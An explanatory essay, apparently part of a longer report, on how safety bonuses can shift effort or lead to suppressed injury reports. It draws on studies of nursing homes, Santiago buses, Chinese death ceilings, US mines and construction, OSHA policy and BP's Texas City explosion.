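Lu's study is a limited guide to safety pay. The homes responded to publicity and the prospect of losing customers, and nobody received a bonus for a better score. The companion paper follows them for less than six months after publication began. It also measures neglected work by inspectors' citations, so stricter inspectors in the pilot states could have produced the same increase. Lu warns that overall quality did not necessarily fall. If the published measures mattered most for residents' health, concentrating on them may have been a good use of limited staff.

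The published scores rely on information from the homes themselves. *Accuracy of infection reporting in US nursing home ratings* cites national research that found homes had reported only 57.5 percent of the falls that put long-stay residents in hospital with a major injury. Poor reporting could explain an improvement in scores only if reporting got worse after publication began, but it still makes a better score weaker evidence of better care.

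Longer studies of the same policy conflict with Lu's findings. One used data from 1999 to 2005 on patients admitted to 13,683 facilities after a hospital stay, and found that published and unpublished aspects of care both improved overall. Another analysis of those years, which also compared pilot states with the rest, found that publication generally had little relation to either quality or consumer demand. The shift Lu observed may have been temporary, or it may have affected daily life in the homes more than medical care. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, examined stronger official pressure and found that citations for poor quality after a central inspection had mixed effects on how well homes then cared for their residents.

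### Bus drivers paid per passenger

Defects and citations are at best indirect evidence about safety, whereas bus accidents in Santiago, Chile, measure it directly. Before 2007, some of the city's bus drivers were paid per passenger and others earned a fixed wage. Those paid per passenger raced each other to the stops, in what people called the War for the Fare, and paid freelancers known as *sapos* to tell them how far ahead the previous bus was.

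*The War for the Fare* (Johnson, Reiley and Muñoz, 2015) compared the two pay systems on similar routes. Passengers waited 13 percent less where drivers were paid per passenger, because these drivers avoided bunching, but they also had 67 percent more accidents per kilometre. The drivers had a strong personal reason to avoid a crash, so the result suggests that concern for one's own safety gives only limited protection against the effects of pay that rewards speed.

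The main weakness is that the groups differed in more than pay. Only two companies paid a fixed wage, according to *How do driver compensation schemes affect bus system performance?*, an account of the same two systems. Those companies may have trained their drivers better or kept their buses in better repair, and cautious drivers may have preferred to work for them. Some of the 67 percent could therefore be due to the companies and the drivers they attracted rather than to pay.

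A simple comparison of injuries under piece rates and hourly wages cannot show whether the pay caused the difference. Employers may use piece rates more often in dangerous trades, and people who worry less about getting hurt may be more willing to accept them. A firm that changed how it paid the same workers for the same tasks would provide better evidence, especially if it could check that they reported their injuries honestly.

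The Santiago drivers were paid for carrying passengers, regardless of accidents. Their crashes are therefore evidence that safety suffers when pay does not reward it, but they are not evidence against tying pay to safety.

### City leaders too old for promotion

In China, city leaders' chances of promotion depend largely on GDP growth, but they cannot be promoted after the age of 57, so leaders past that age have less to gain from growth. In *GDP or Life?*, Hu compared cities whose leaders could still be promoted with cities whose leaders could not, and found that deaths in workplace accidents fell by 19.3 percent once a city's leaders had reached 58.

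Hu attributes the difference to regulation. While leaders still have a chance of promotion, their governments selectively ease safety rules in less hazardous industries. Changes in the size of the economy or the mix of industries do not explain the fall in deaths. A machine-learning analysis of the cities' annual government reports also found that workplace safety received more attention once leaders no longer had a chance of promotion. This supports Holmström's advice to weaken rewards for tasks that compete with one that is hard to measure, although the Chinese rule was not intended to do this.

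Most of the fall in accidents came from smaller ones, while the number of major accidents hardly changed. A major accident brings a national investigation and can end a leader's career, whereas smaller ones attract little attention from superiors. Ambitious leaders therefore had reason to guard against major accidents, which would block their promotion, and to tolerate more of the smaller ones. Of all the field evidence, this result comes closest to showing that effort moved between two kinds of safety. But major accidents are rare, so a moderate change in their number would be hard to detect.

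Leaders aged 58 also differ from younger ones in ways unrelated to promotion, such as experience and time in office, any of which could affect safety. Concealment is a less likely explanation for the fall in recorded deaths, since leaders who still hope for promotion have more reason to hide deaths. If leaders became more honest at 58, recorded deaths would have gone up.

The study mainly shows the effects of rewarding growth while imposing little penalty for ordinary accidents. China's ceilings on accidental deaths are a separate case.

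### A safety bonus at a simulated plant

In *Incentive Schemes Increase Risky Behavior in a Safety-Critical Working Task*, Brandhorst and Kluge (2022) trained 59 students to start up a simulated wastewater plant, since researchers can't ethically tempt real plant operators to break safety rules. The students learned a ten-step start-up procedure. They then read a newspaper story about an explosion at another of the company's plants and learned three extra steps, which were compulsory from then on. The longer procedure was safer but slower.

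The students started the plant 36 more times, once for each simulated week. They could earn up to €1 a week, half for output and half for following the safe procedure. The software announced that it would audit nine of the 36 weeks, and anyone it caught using the old procedure lost that week's pay.

One group received only this weekly pay. A second group expected a bonus that would bring their earnings to €50 if they reached 90 percent of the maximum for both output and safety. A third group received €50 at the start and expected to repay part of it if they missed either 90 percent mark. Everyone ended up with €50.

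The students on weekly pay broke the rule an average of 0.67 times out of a possible 36, compared with 4.50 in the bonus group and 3.33 in the group given money up front. Both of these groups broke it significantly more often than the students on weekly pay, but the difference between the two could be due to chance.

Brandhorst and Kluge's experiment tested the effect of adding a threshold target to existing safety pay. The weekly group also had an incentive scheme, since half of its pay depended on following the safe procedure. Comparing against that group therefore does not test their conclusion that the mere presence of an incentive scheme increases risky behaviour.

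This study isn't a clean test of effort shifting either, because the researchers designed the pay so that a student could use the safe procedure and still earn the maximum for output. They suggest that the promise of a bonus made people feel they could gain more by breaking the rule.

The terms of the bonus suggest a simpler explanation, that the threshold weakened the students' reason to be safe by cancelling the small penalties for individual violations. A student on weekly pay lost money for every week in which he skipped the extra steps. In the bonus group, a student who reached both 90 percent marks had his earnings raised to €50, whatever he had lost along the way. He could ignore the safe procedure completely in three of the 36 weeks and still reach 91.7 percent for safety. Within that margin, the extra steps earned him nothing, and skipping them saved effort. The money up front worked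 in the same way.

The result needs repeating with more people. Brandhorst and Kluge had calculated that they needed 251 participants, more than four times as many as they could recruit. Violations in the bonus group also varied widely (mean 4.50, standard deviation 6.81), so a few students may have committed most of them. The students also faced no risk of injury, because the explosions were simulated.

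### How much effort shifts, and when

The field studies found effects in the direction the model predicts, but the sizes of those effects can't be combined into a single estimate. In Fujian, a 1 percent increase in hourly output was associated with a 1.87 percent increase in the defect rate. In Santiago, passengers waited 13 percent less but there were 67 percent more accidents, some of which may have been unrelated to pay. The outcomes of the neglected work also have very different baselines, so a large percentage increase in a rare defect may matter less than a small increase in workplace deaths.

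These figures don't measure how much unmeasured safety a firm loses when it pays for measured safety. The Fujian bonus was worth 40 percent of base pay, far more than the safety part of most executives' bonuses, so the usual corporate scheme may shift less effort. But the Fujian bonus lasted only a day, and a scheme that runs for years may shift more effort because people have time to discover which work nobody checks.

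The evidence is more useful for showing when effort shifts. In Fujian, effort shifted when managers couldn't tell who had made a faulty item, but not in one of the same factories when they could observe the quality of the work. Workers on an hourly wage, whose output the bonus could still raise, shifted their effort, while those already on piece rates showed no clear sign of doing so. In the nursing homes, the unpublished work that declined was the kind least related to the published measures. A safety bonus is therefore most likely to draw effort away from other safety work when people are short of time, the bonus is large enough to change their habits, and nobody can trace the neglected work to them.

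An employer could test for effort shifting directly by paying some crews, chosen at random, for their results on one safety measure and having inspectors secretly check hazards that the measure leaves out. The inspectors would have to report anything dangerous at once, which would protect the crews but make any neglect harder to measure.

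## Lower reported harm without lower actual harm

Report suppression, which includes staying silent and delaying or reclassifying reports, improves measured safety without anyone doing more safety work. When a bonus shifts effort instead, people at least do more of some kind of safety work.

Hiding injuries is often the cheapest way to earn safety pay, because it costs nothing until somebody gets hurt. Suppose the eight roofers average half an injury a year, so about 4 percent of months bring at least one. Fitting guardrails costs the crew $400 a month in output pay. Even if the rails prevented every injury, they would protect only about $65 of bonus a month on average, which is 4 percent of $1,600. If a roofer breaks a finger, not reporting it saves the whole $1,600, provided nobody finds out.

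Hiding an injury mostly harms the injured man. He goes without treatment, and perhaps without workers' compensation, the insurance that covers injuries at work, to save $200 for himself and $1,400 for the others. He may do it out of loyalty or fear of what they would say. But a crew can't hide a fall that breaks a man's back. Workers can therefore hide mainly minor injuries on their own, and they usually need help from a supervisor, a clinic or an official to hide serious ones.

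### How an injury stays out of the record

The simplest way to lower reported harm is to leave injuries unreported. Peters and Kosmoski, of the US research institute for workplace safety (NIOSH), list the usual reasons workers do this. They fear reprisals, losing a reward, or angering colleagues who would lose theirs. They also may not want to seem like complainers, or may think the injury is too small to mention. Peters and Kosmoski cite research suggesting that government databases miss about 60 percent of injuries. That figure covers workplaces with and without bonuses, so it doesn't show how many injuries go unreported because of safety pay.

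An employer can also handle an injury so that it doesn't have to be recorded. According to GAO, OSHA requires employers to record a work injury if it leads to days off, restricted work, a transfer to another job, loss of consciousness or medical treatment beyond first aid. A manager who wants a low injury rate therefore has a reason to prefer a bandage to stitches, and to get an injured worker back on site the next morning.

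One coal miner told the NIOSH researchers about a shift that went more than 500 days without a recorded injury. During that time, he said, men had broken a leg and a foot. They got one day to see a doctor and then came back to work, and those who couldn't do their jobs spent the day in the office. An injured man may prefer a day in the office to a day at home, so bringing him in isn't always abusive. But it can keep a lost day off the record even when he is unfit to work.

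Reclassification means recording an injury in a category that doesn't count. The best-documented case comes from three nuclear plants of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the US government. TVA had hired Stone & Webster, a subsidiary of the Shaw Group, for maintenance and other work. According to *United States v. Cardin* (Alarcón, 2014), the contract provided for bonuses if recordable injuries and injuries causing lost time stayed below set levels. The contractor employed Walter Cardin to treat injured workers, document their injuries and recommend how to classify them. His recommendations helped determine whether an injury would count against the bonus.

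The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Shaw Group Safety Manager At TVA Nuclear Sites Sentenced* (2013) reports that the trial evidence covered more than 80 injuries that Cardin had not properly recorded, including broken bones, torn ligaments and hernias. SHRM's *OSHA Policy on Safety Incentives Makes Waves*, an article from a human resources association, says he had labelled injuries as non-recordable, as causing no lost time or as unrelated to work. The false rates brought the Shaw Group more than $2.5 million in safety bonuses. Some workers testified that the fraud had prevented or delayed proper treatment of their injuries.

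A jury convicted Cardin in 2012, and the judge sentenced him to 78 months in prison. The Shaw Group had already agreed in 2008 to repay twice the bonuses, without admitting wrongdoing. Cardin testified that he was only the first of three people who assessed each injury and that his superiors were responsible for the errors. By the time of his appeal, he conceded that nearly all the injuries were recordable. The appeal court upheld the conviction and sentence. The case shows that people will suppress serious injuries too when they control the paperwork and enough money depends on it. It can't show how often this happens, because investigators needed six years and more than 500,000 documents to prove it at three sites.

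Delayed reporting is harder to recognize as suppression. A roofer who hurts his back on the 28th can wait until the first of the next month to report it, which protects one month's bonus but risks the next. Some employers punish late reports for this reason, but a worker who twists his ankle may not realize until the next day that he has injured it. OSHA used that example in 2016 guidance to show how a rigid deadline can become unlawful retaliation, according to *OSHA Issues Guidance on How it Will Enforce New Anti-Retaliation Regulation* by Constangy, a law firm that advises employers. A worker who has missed the deadline may also decide that it's safer not to report the injury at all.

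A bonus for a whole crew adds pressure from colleagues. One of the mines offered everyone a bonus for moving its heavy longwall cutting equipment by a set date, and a second bonus of the same size if nobody lost work time to an injury during the move. A miner said that if someone reported an injury, "everyone would hate that person". Another remembered a man who hid an injury so that his shift wouldn't blame him for losing the bonus. Peters and Kosmoski point out that the same pressure can do good, because it gives miners a reason to watch out for each other and fix hazards.

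### China's death ceilings

Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, chose to study China's death ceilings because deaths should be much harder to hide than broken fingers. They reasoned that if officials could manipulate death counts, less definite measures would be even easier to manipulate.

The central government introduced the ceilings in February 2004, after a series of severe and well-publicized accidents. Besides the overall ceiling, its work safety agency set separate ceilings in each province for coal mining, farming, railways, fires, roads and other categories. The government aimed to cut deaths by 2.5 percent in 2004, with further cuts to follow. Provinces reported their deaths every quarter, and the *People's Daily* published the figures. Each ceiling was a threshold target. In the American Economic Association's *Staying beneath the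 death ceiling* (2017), Fisman gives the example of a province with a ceiling of 1,300 deaths. At 1,300 its leaders would suffer no consequences, but at 1,301 they probably wouldn't win promotion.

Fisman and Wang collected the published figures for 2005 to 2012 and divided each province's deaths in each category by the ceiling for that category. A ratio of one or less meant the province had met its target. The ratio for total accidental deaths averaged 0.94, so most provinces finished the year close to their ceilings.

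They then tested for a jump in the number of provinces at one, where deaths equal the ceiling. Nobody can control accidents precisely, so if officials report honestly, about as many provinces should finish just above the ceiling as just below it. They fitted one curve to the number of cases below the ceiling and another to the number above it, and checked whether the two curves met. For total deaths the curves were far apart, with many provinces just below the ceiling and very few just above. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Each separate category also showed a significant jump, which was smallest for fires and for accidents that killed three or more people, whose deaths are probably the hardest to conceal or reclassify.

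The figures for the first nine months provide a check, because an official has no reason to care whether deaths at the end of September are just above or just below three-quarters of the annual ceiling. Fisman and Wang found no significant jump at that threshold except in coal mining (p = 0.028). If the eight categories tested were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about one time in five. The jump at the annual ceiling thus appeared mainly in the last quarter, when officials could see how close they were to it.

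One way to stay under the death ceiling was to change how deaths were counted. According to a 2007 newspaper report, a person injured in traffic counted as a road death only if he died within seven days, and a death on the eighth day was recorded as natural. A hospital that kept a dying patient alive past the seventh day therefore helped its province meet the ceiling. The extra care may have saved a few patients, but for the others it changed only how their deaths were recorded. The classification of workplace deaths also left room for judgement. In 2007 the safety agency had to issue a note explaining, among other things, that accidental deaths at unlicensed firms were workplace deaths.

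Officials could also have produced a jump at the ceiling without misreporting deaths. A province close to its ceiling by October might close its most dangerous mines until the new year, which would save lives and keep the total under the ceiling. Prevention of this kind could explain some of the coal figures, but it is a poor explanation for the figures on total deaths, because nearly 80 percent of those deaths happened on the roads, where officials have much less control over the last few deaths of the year.

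If officials were falsifying their figures, they could have reported totals far below the ceiling. Fisman and Wang suggest that very low figures might have prompted an audit. Reporting fewer deaths also lowered the next year's ceiling, because the central government based it largely on the previous year's reported deaths. Other things equal, a province that reported 10 percent fewer deaths got a ceiling roughly 5 or 6 percent lower the next year. Fisman and Wang looked for provinces that had exaggerated their deaths to get a higher ceiling, but found no sign of it.

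Some provinces passed the pressure down to cities under rules called "No safety, no promotion". After adopting such a rule, a province was about 10 percentage points less likely to exceed a ceiling, compared with a usual rate of 19 percent, though the estimate is imprecise. Fisman and Wang suggest that the rules gave city and provincial officials a common interest in meeting the ceilings. They could have cooperated to prevent accidents or to agree on which deaths to report. Among provinces that met their ceilings, the ratios were almost the same with and without the rule, so the rule seems to have affected cases near the ceiling.

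The ceilings appeared to work, since reported deaths across all categories fell by about 45 percent between 2005 and 2012. Fisman and Wang think manipulation very probably played a significant part, but they stress that they cannot rule out a real improvement. They had no reliable figures for industrial output or spending on safety, and no independent count of the dead. Provinces may have made work much safer and then adjusted only the last few deaths, or they may have achieved most of the fall by reclassifying deaths. A jump at the ceiling is good evidence that officials were managing the number, but it is little help in estimating how much of the fall was false, because a province just above the ceiling can get below it by adjusting its count by only a handful of deaths.

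Chinese officials compete for promotion, so each has a reason to notice when a rival's figures are false. Liu (2023), in *Where Are the Missing Dead?*, argues that officials will therefore report honestly where rivals can see the outcome and misreport where they can't. She compared industries where rivals could monitor one another with industries where they couldn't, before and after the authorities added a cap on deaths to officials' evaluations. Reported casualties fell by 33.8 percent and accidents by 29.4 percent, but the whole decline came from industries where rivals couldn't monitor one another.

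A real improvement in safety should have lowered deaths in both kinds of industry, so Liu's result suggests that much of the reported decline came from misreporting. This is a stronger claim than Fisman and Wang make. The inference assumes that the two groups of industries were about equally easy to make safer. If the accidents that rivals can't see are also the easiest to prevent, honest officials would have produced the same pattern.

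### Bonuses, discipline and silence in ordinary workplaces

There is less evidence on everyday safety bonuses than employers' and unions' confident statements suggest. GAO reviewed 26 studies of workplace safety from 2001 to 2011 and found only two that tested whether an incentive programme affected reporting. Neither found an effect. Only one, a survey of nurses in two states, examined rewards for low injury rates; the other examined behaviour-based rewards. The survey asked nurses about reporting where they worked, and GAO warned that their impressions might differ from actual reporting.

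Several of the more than 50 experts and industry officials GAO interviewed nevertheless thought that such bonuses discouraged reporting. They expected underreporting to be worst when an injury is minor or easy to hide, the reward is large, and a whole team stands to lose it. Their view is plausible and fits the economic argument, but it is an opinion about incentives, not a measurement of hidden injuries.

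Bonuses have a better record than penalties in the best survey of building workers. For *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters*, Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues (2013) questioned 1,020 apprentices at training schools in and around St Louis and Chicago. The apprentices answered anonymously, and 85 percent of those approached took part. Fewer than half thought that people on their current site reported injuries always or most of the time, and almost a third thought they rarely or never did.

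The apprentices' answers depended on how the site treated injuries. The middle columns of the table give the share of apprentices who thought people reported injuries always or most of the time. The ratios are as published.

| Practice at the current site | With the practice | Without it | Ratio (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes for individuals without injuries | 56% | 45% | 1.23 (1.04 to 1.46) |
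| Prizes for crews with few reported injuries | 57% | 46% | 1.26 (1.03 to 1.53) |
| Rewards for supervisors with few reported injuries | 47% | 47% | 1.00 (0.75 to 1.33) |
| Discipline, or threats of it, for injured workers | 24% | 48% | 0.51 (0.34 to 0.78) |

Sites that used discipline had about half as much injury reporting as other sites. Only 30 percent of apprentices on those sites felt they could report an injury without worrying about their jobs, compared with 66 percent of the others. Reporting was slightly higher where workers could win prizes, the opposite of what critics of safety bonuses expect, but Lipscomb and colleagues describe the evidence of any link between prizes and reporting as minimal.

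The results do not rule out the possibility that prizes suppress reporting. Employers that give prizes may also take safety more seriously in other ways, and sites with prizes were more likely to have safety coaching. Lipscomb and colleagues had too few apprentices under each combination of practices to separate these influences. The survey also relied on what apprentices knew about their colleagues. They can't know about injuries that others have hidden well, so a site where suppression works perfectly might look like one where everybody reports. Lipscomb and colleagues caution that their survey shows associations, not causes.

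The finding about discipline rests on only 70 apprentices, and employers who punish injured workers may also discourage reports in other ways. But the difference is large, and many apprentices explained it in their comments. They described men who reported an injury and lost their jobs two or three months later, once attention to it had faded. A worker who expects that could lose far more than a prize. Discipline for being injured is also a form of safety pay, so the survey fits the idea that the size of the loss matters more than whether the employer calls the scheme an incentive.

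The interviews at American coal mines support the critics more directly. NIOSH assessed safety culture at five underground mines between 2009 and 2012, and four of them gave every miner a bonus or gift if nobody reported an injury over a set period. Only one mine systematically rewarded miners for preventing accidents. Of the 1,356 miners who answered a questionnaire, just 45.7 percent agreed that management didn't tolerate retaliation against people who raised concerns.

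The miners' stories show that some of them hid or disguised injuries because of a bonus, but not how many did, or whether the mines would have had fewer hidden injuries or more real ones without their bonuses. All five mines also paid for production, which gives miners another reason not to stop work and fill in a form. Peters and Kosmoski suggest making safety bonuses smaller, rather than abolishing them, and basing them on precautions, such as checking for methane, instead of on injuries.

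### Telling suppression from improvement

To tell whether an injury rate fell because work became safer or because injury reports were suppressed, an investigator has to find something that only one of these would change.

Results that bunch just on the right side of a target are one sign of underreporting, as in China. Detecting this pattern requires data from many sites or many years and a target above zero, so it won't work for the roofers, whose target is zero. An investigator could instead look at the timing of their reports within a month. Once the crew has lost its bonus by reporting one injury, reporting a second costs it nothing. If injuries are reported faster after the first report than before it, the crew has probably been hiding some. The roofers might also become careless once the bonus is gone, but carelessness should increase serious injuries as well as minor ones.

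The ratio of minor to severe injuries helps for the same reason. Suppose a factory records 40 minor injuries and 4 severe ones in the year before it introduces a bonus. If it becomes twice as safe, it should record about 20 and 2 the next year, and the ratio stays at 10 to 1. If it records 20 and 4, the ratio has fallen to 5 to 1, which suggests that workers are hiding minor injuries. Honest reporting tends to produce a high ratio. Lipscomb and colleagues describe a university construction project in Colorado that rewarded workers and supervisors for having few injuries but penalized them for failing to report injuries. The project recorded many minor injuries and few serious ones, which they take as a sign that it rewarded safety rather than underreporting.

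The ratio can mislead by chance because severe injuries are rare. A factory that averages four a year will have two or fewer in about one year in four through luck alone. The ratio can also fall because effort has shifted. If the factory hands out better gloves but neglects its machine guards, cuts become rarer while amputations don't, even if everybody reports honestly. An investigator who blamed underreporting would then be mistaken, although the lower injury rate would still overstate the gain in safety.

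Comparing the employer's log with medical or insurance records provides better evidence, because it can identify particular injuries missing from the log. Researchers used this method to find the serious falls that American nursing homes had failed to report. At Cardin's trial, prosecutors relied on medical records and the testimony of almost 40 injured employees. Some experts told GAO that researchers can seldom make such comparisons because they have no access to workers' medical records, and that this is partly why so little is known about the effect of safety bonuses.

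An investigator who relied only on workers' compensation claims would miss many injuries that a doctor had treated. Of the 314 carpenters who had ever been injured at work, 66 percent had sought medical care for an injury, but only 23 percent had filed a claim. About 15 percent of all the apprentices knew of colleagues who had used their private health insurance for a work injury instead. The most common explanation, which 64 percent of these apprentices gave, was that employers look unfavourably on people who claim compensation, while 37 percent mentioned discipline or the loss of prizes.

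Finding many injuries missing from a company's log doesn't show that a bonus caused the omissions. Workers without bonuses also leave injuries unreported, and careless record-keeping can omit as many cases as dishonesty. An investigator would need to compare the log with medical records before and after the bonus began, and do the same at similar sites that never had one. If the gap between the log and the medical records widened only where the company introduced a bonus, suppression would be the most likely explanation.

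### What American employers may do

American law has long protected workers who report injuries, but OSHA has changed its position on whether a bonus can count as punishing them. *Employer Safety Incentive and Disincentive Policies and Practices* (Fairfax, 2012) told OSHA's regional offices that some bonuses and penalties could discourage reports and break the law against retaliation. The memo's examples included prize draws open only to uninjured employees and bonuses for teams with no injuries. *OSHA Issues Memo on Employer Safety Incentive and Disincentive Policies and Practices* (2012), from AGC, an association of building contractors, also lists the policy of disciplining everyone who is injured, whatever the circumstances.

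OSHA mostly relied on persuasion. It bars employers with rate-based bonuses from a scheme that exempts especially safe workplaces from routine inspections. According to SHRM, dozens of companies in the scheme gave up such bonuses to keep their place, a few left instead, and OSHA expelled one that refused to do either. In November 2012 Exel, a warehouse contractor for the chocolate maker Hershey, agreed in a settlement to end payments based on reported injuries at all 300 of its American sites. An OSHA official said that the agency had asked employers who objected to its policy for evidence that rate-based bonuses improved safety, and that none had supplied any. GAO's 2012 review showed that OSHA had little evidence of its own that the bonuses suppressed reports. GAO records that, on its advice, OSHA extended the ban in 2013 to a similar scheme for small employers, and that in 2015 OSHA added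 a description of the problem to its inspectors' manual.

In May 2016 OSHA went further and issued a regulation that forbids employers to retaliate against anyone for reporting an injury or illness. Lawyers for employers read the preamble as suggesting that safety incentive programmes were generally suspect. Guidance later that year distinguished between substantial rewards, which could deter a reasonable worker from reporting, and token ones. Constangy concluded that OSHA would probably accept a pizza party, a T-shirt or a cap.

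OSHA changed course in a memo dated 11 October 2018. It said that the regulation does not prohibit rate-based bonuses, and that an employer may withhold a bonus because of a reported injury if it has taken adequate precautions to ensure workers feel free to report. A statement that workers won't suffer for reporting may not be enough, especially when they stand to lose a substantial reward. The memo suggests training workers in their right to report, paying people who point out hazards, and accurately assessing whether workers are willing to report injuries. It overrides any conflicting earlier OSHA guidance. OSHA's whistleblower website now marks Fairfax's memo as archived and warns that it may no longer represent the agency's policy.

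That remains the position in 2026. The government's online text of the regulation, eCFR's *Employee involvement*, was current to 6 August 2026. According to the legal website FindLaw, employers must have a reasonable procedure for reporting injuries, and a procedure isn't reasonable if it would discourage a reasonable employee from reporting accurately. OSHA lists the 2018 memo as its only letter of interpretation on the ban on retaliation.

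The roofers' employer may therefore keep his no-injury bonus, as long as he takes real precautions to make sure they still report injuries. A notice in the site office probably wouldn't be enough. He might ask the roofers anonymously whether they'd report a broken finger, much as NIOSH asked the miners about retaliation. If half of them said no, that would give him reason to doubt his injury rate and an inspector reason to doubt his precautions. The ban on retaliation does less for the man who has already taped up his finger, because he made no report for his employer to punish.

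## Rare disasters and short bonus periods

Even if every worker reported every injury, a yearly bonus would still favour preventing cuts and falls over preventing explosions. A careless crew will usually have more injuries in a year than a careful one, but a refinery will almost certainly go the year without an explosion whether its manager is careful or careless.

If injuries happen independently, a crew of 100 that averages one recordable injury a year will have an injury-free year 37 percent of the time. A crew whose work is twice as dangerous will still have one 13.5 percent of the time. An employer who pays a bonus for an injury-free year would therefore pay the more dangerous crew about one year in seven and deny the safer crew a bonus nearly two years in three. The bonus is a poor measure of how safely either crew works, but it does give them a reason to be careful. The more dangerous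 crew would raise its chance of a bonus by 23 percentage points if it halved its injury rate.

Suppose a refinery manager neglects pipes and valves, which doubles the yearly risk of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. The chance of three years without a disaster falls only from 99.7 percent to 99.4 percent. The chance of one year without a disaster falls by a tenth of a percentage point, whereas doubling the danger changed the crew's odds by more than 200 times as much. A company would need ten years of records from 100 such refineries to get the crew's odds, with a 37 percent chance of no disaster if every manager was careful and a 13.5 percent chance if every manager was neglectful.

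If neglecting repairs adds 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a disaster, and a disaster would cost the manager a $100,000 bonus, the neglect costs him an average of $100 a year. If skipping the repairs also saves the refinery $1 million a year and adds $5,000 to his bonus for controlling costs, he gains 50 times what he loses. His conscience or fear for his career or life may stop him, but he still has a financial incentive to skip the repairs. Pay alone would cancel that incentive only if he stood to lose $5 million in a disaster.

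The company's own interest is different. The Texas City explosion caused financial losses of more than $1.5 billion, according to the official investigation, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). An extra 1-in-1,000 risk of such a loss each year costs an average of $1.5 million a year, which is more than the $1 million saved on repairs, even without counting the deaths. Hopkins, in *For whom does safety pay?*, draws on research into disasters such as Bhopal and Piper Alpha to argue that even if safety pays in the abstract, that is irrelevant unless it pays the people who make the decisions.

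Neglect may also take years to become dangerous. If a pipe can go four years without inspection before corrosion makes it likely to burst, a manager who skips inspections and leaves after three years collects three annual bonuses for low costs. His successor can pay for the overdue work and miss her own cost target, or leave the pipe for the next person. If a manager does the repairs, the cost counts against him and the benefit comes after he has gone.

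### How much luck there is in an injury rate

The recordable injury rate is a weak guide to safety performance, even for the common injuries it counts. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, analysed 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies and attributed 96 to 98 percent of the variation in the rate to chance. They needed at least 100 months of data before past rates predicted future ones reasonably well, and concluded that companies using the rate to judge performance are probably rewarding luck.

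They illustrate this with two hypothetical companies. One records 7 injuries in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4, and the other records 24 in 6 million hours, a rate of 0.8. The first rate is nearly twice the second, but the difference may be chance, because the first company's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.69 to 2.95 and the second's anywhere from 0.54 to 1.19. To estimate a rate of 1.00 to within 0.05, a company would need about 300 million hours of work, or a year's work by 150,000 people.

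Hallowell and colleagues also found no association between the injury rate and deaths. They take this as evidence against the old assumption that minor and severe injuries share the same causes and occur in a fixed ratio. If they are right, comparing minor with severe injuries is a less reliable way to detect unreported injuries.

This finding is less certain than the one about luck, which follows from simple probability. Deaths are so rare that the records of ten companies could easily fail to show a real association. Hallowell and colleagues also say their data cover 3.26 trillion hours of work, which would require each company to employ about 11 million people full time. They may have meant billions, but the error is a reason to be cautious about results that depend on the data.

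SHP's *Safety Metrics*, however, cites NIOSH mining research that used a very large dataset and found strong evidence that measures such as injury rates can predict later levels of fatal events. A regulator with records from a whole industry may therefore learn something from injury rates that one company can't. But workers also die in falls and vehicle accidents, so a measure that predicts deaths in general may not predict explosions.

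### What BP rewarded at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at the Texas City refinery were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The level gauge showed the level falling while the tower was overfilling, and a separate alarm did not sound. Liquid shot out of a vent stack, a 1950s design with no flare to burn it off safely, and the vapour exploded. The explosion killed 15 people, all contractors working in and around trailers that BP had placed as close as 37 metres to the equipment. Managers had known before the restart that the gauge and two other instruments were faulty.

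According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the BP refinery's bonus scheme gave "cost leadership" a weight of 50 percent and safety 10 percent. In 2003 and 2004, the scheme's only safety measure was the recordable injury rate. BP also used performance contracts to help set managers' pay. These covered deaths, injuries, days off work and vehicle accidents, but not process safety. Health, safety and environmental items together usually made up less than 20 percent of a contract.

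The refinery was doing well on the measure used in the bonus. In July 2004 its managers reported a "best ever" injury rate to the head of BP's refining and marketing business. Three people died in accidents at the site that year, but BP's version of the rate counted a death the same as any other recordable injury. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the refinery's leader told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever". He also praised the safety work that had led a BP vice president to raise their bonus scores.

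The plant was in poor condition. Maintenance spending fell by 41 percent between 1992 and 1999, mostly under the previous owner, Amoco. After merging with Amoco, BP told its refineries to cut costs by another 25 percent, and Texas City came close to doing so. Maintenance spending rose by a third in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase went to breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. Leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

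In March 2004 a furnace pipe burst at a BP refinery, causing a fire that did $30 million of damage. The year before, an inspector had recommended examining the piping, but nobody had done so. BP's own investigators found that people at the refinery would "justify putting off repairs to the future".

Two months before the explosion, consultants from the Telos Group reported on a survey of 1,080 employees and interviews with 112. Workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about catastrophes. The consultants wrote that individual safety received closer attention "because it 'counted' for or against managers on their current watch". The consequences of neglecting the plant might come later, on someone else's watch. The consultants also said they had never seen so many changes of leadership and reorganizations in such a short time.

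### What the investigators found about pay

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that rewards at Texas City focused on personal safety instead of process safety. It also found that cost-cutting, underinvestment and production pressure had impaired process safety. These findings do not include a case of someone skipping a repair to earn a bonus.

The clearest link between the injury rate and the disaster is the rate's effect on what senior executives believed. BP's vice president for health and safety in refining said they had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved. They could have made the same mistake even if nobody's pay had depended on the rate.

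The best evidence on the effect of pay itself comes from safety work that BP stopped rewarding. In 2002 the refinery completed 95 percent of the actions that its process safety programme required. BP removed this measure from the bonus formula in 2003, and by 2004 the figure had fallen to 79 percent, against a target of 90 percent. The process safety manager also said that the rate had fallen since the change. Removing the measure may well have caused the drop, but the evidence comes from a single refinery that was also short of money.

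BP also commissioned a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at all five of its American refineries. The Baker Panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) had no mandate to determine the root causes of the explosion. Izundu reported in the *Oil & Gas Journal* that the panel concluded BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety.

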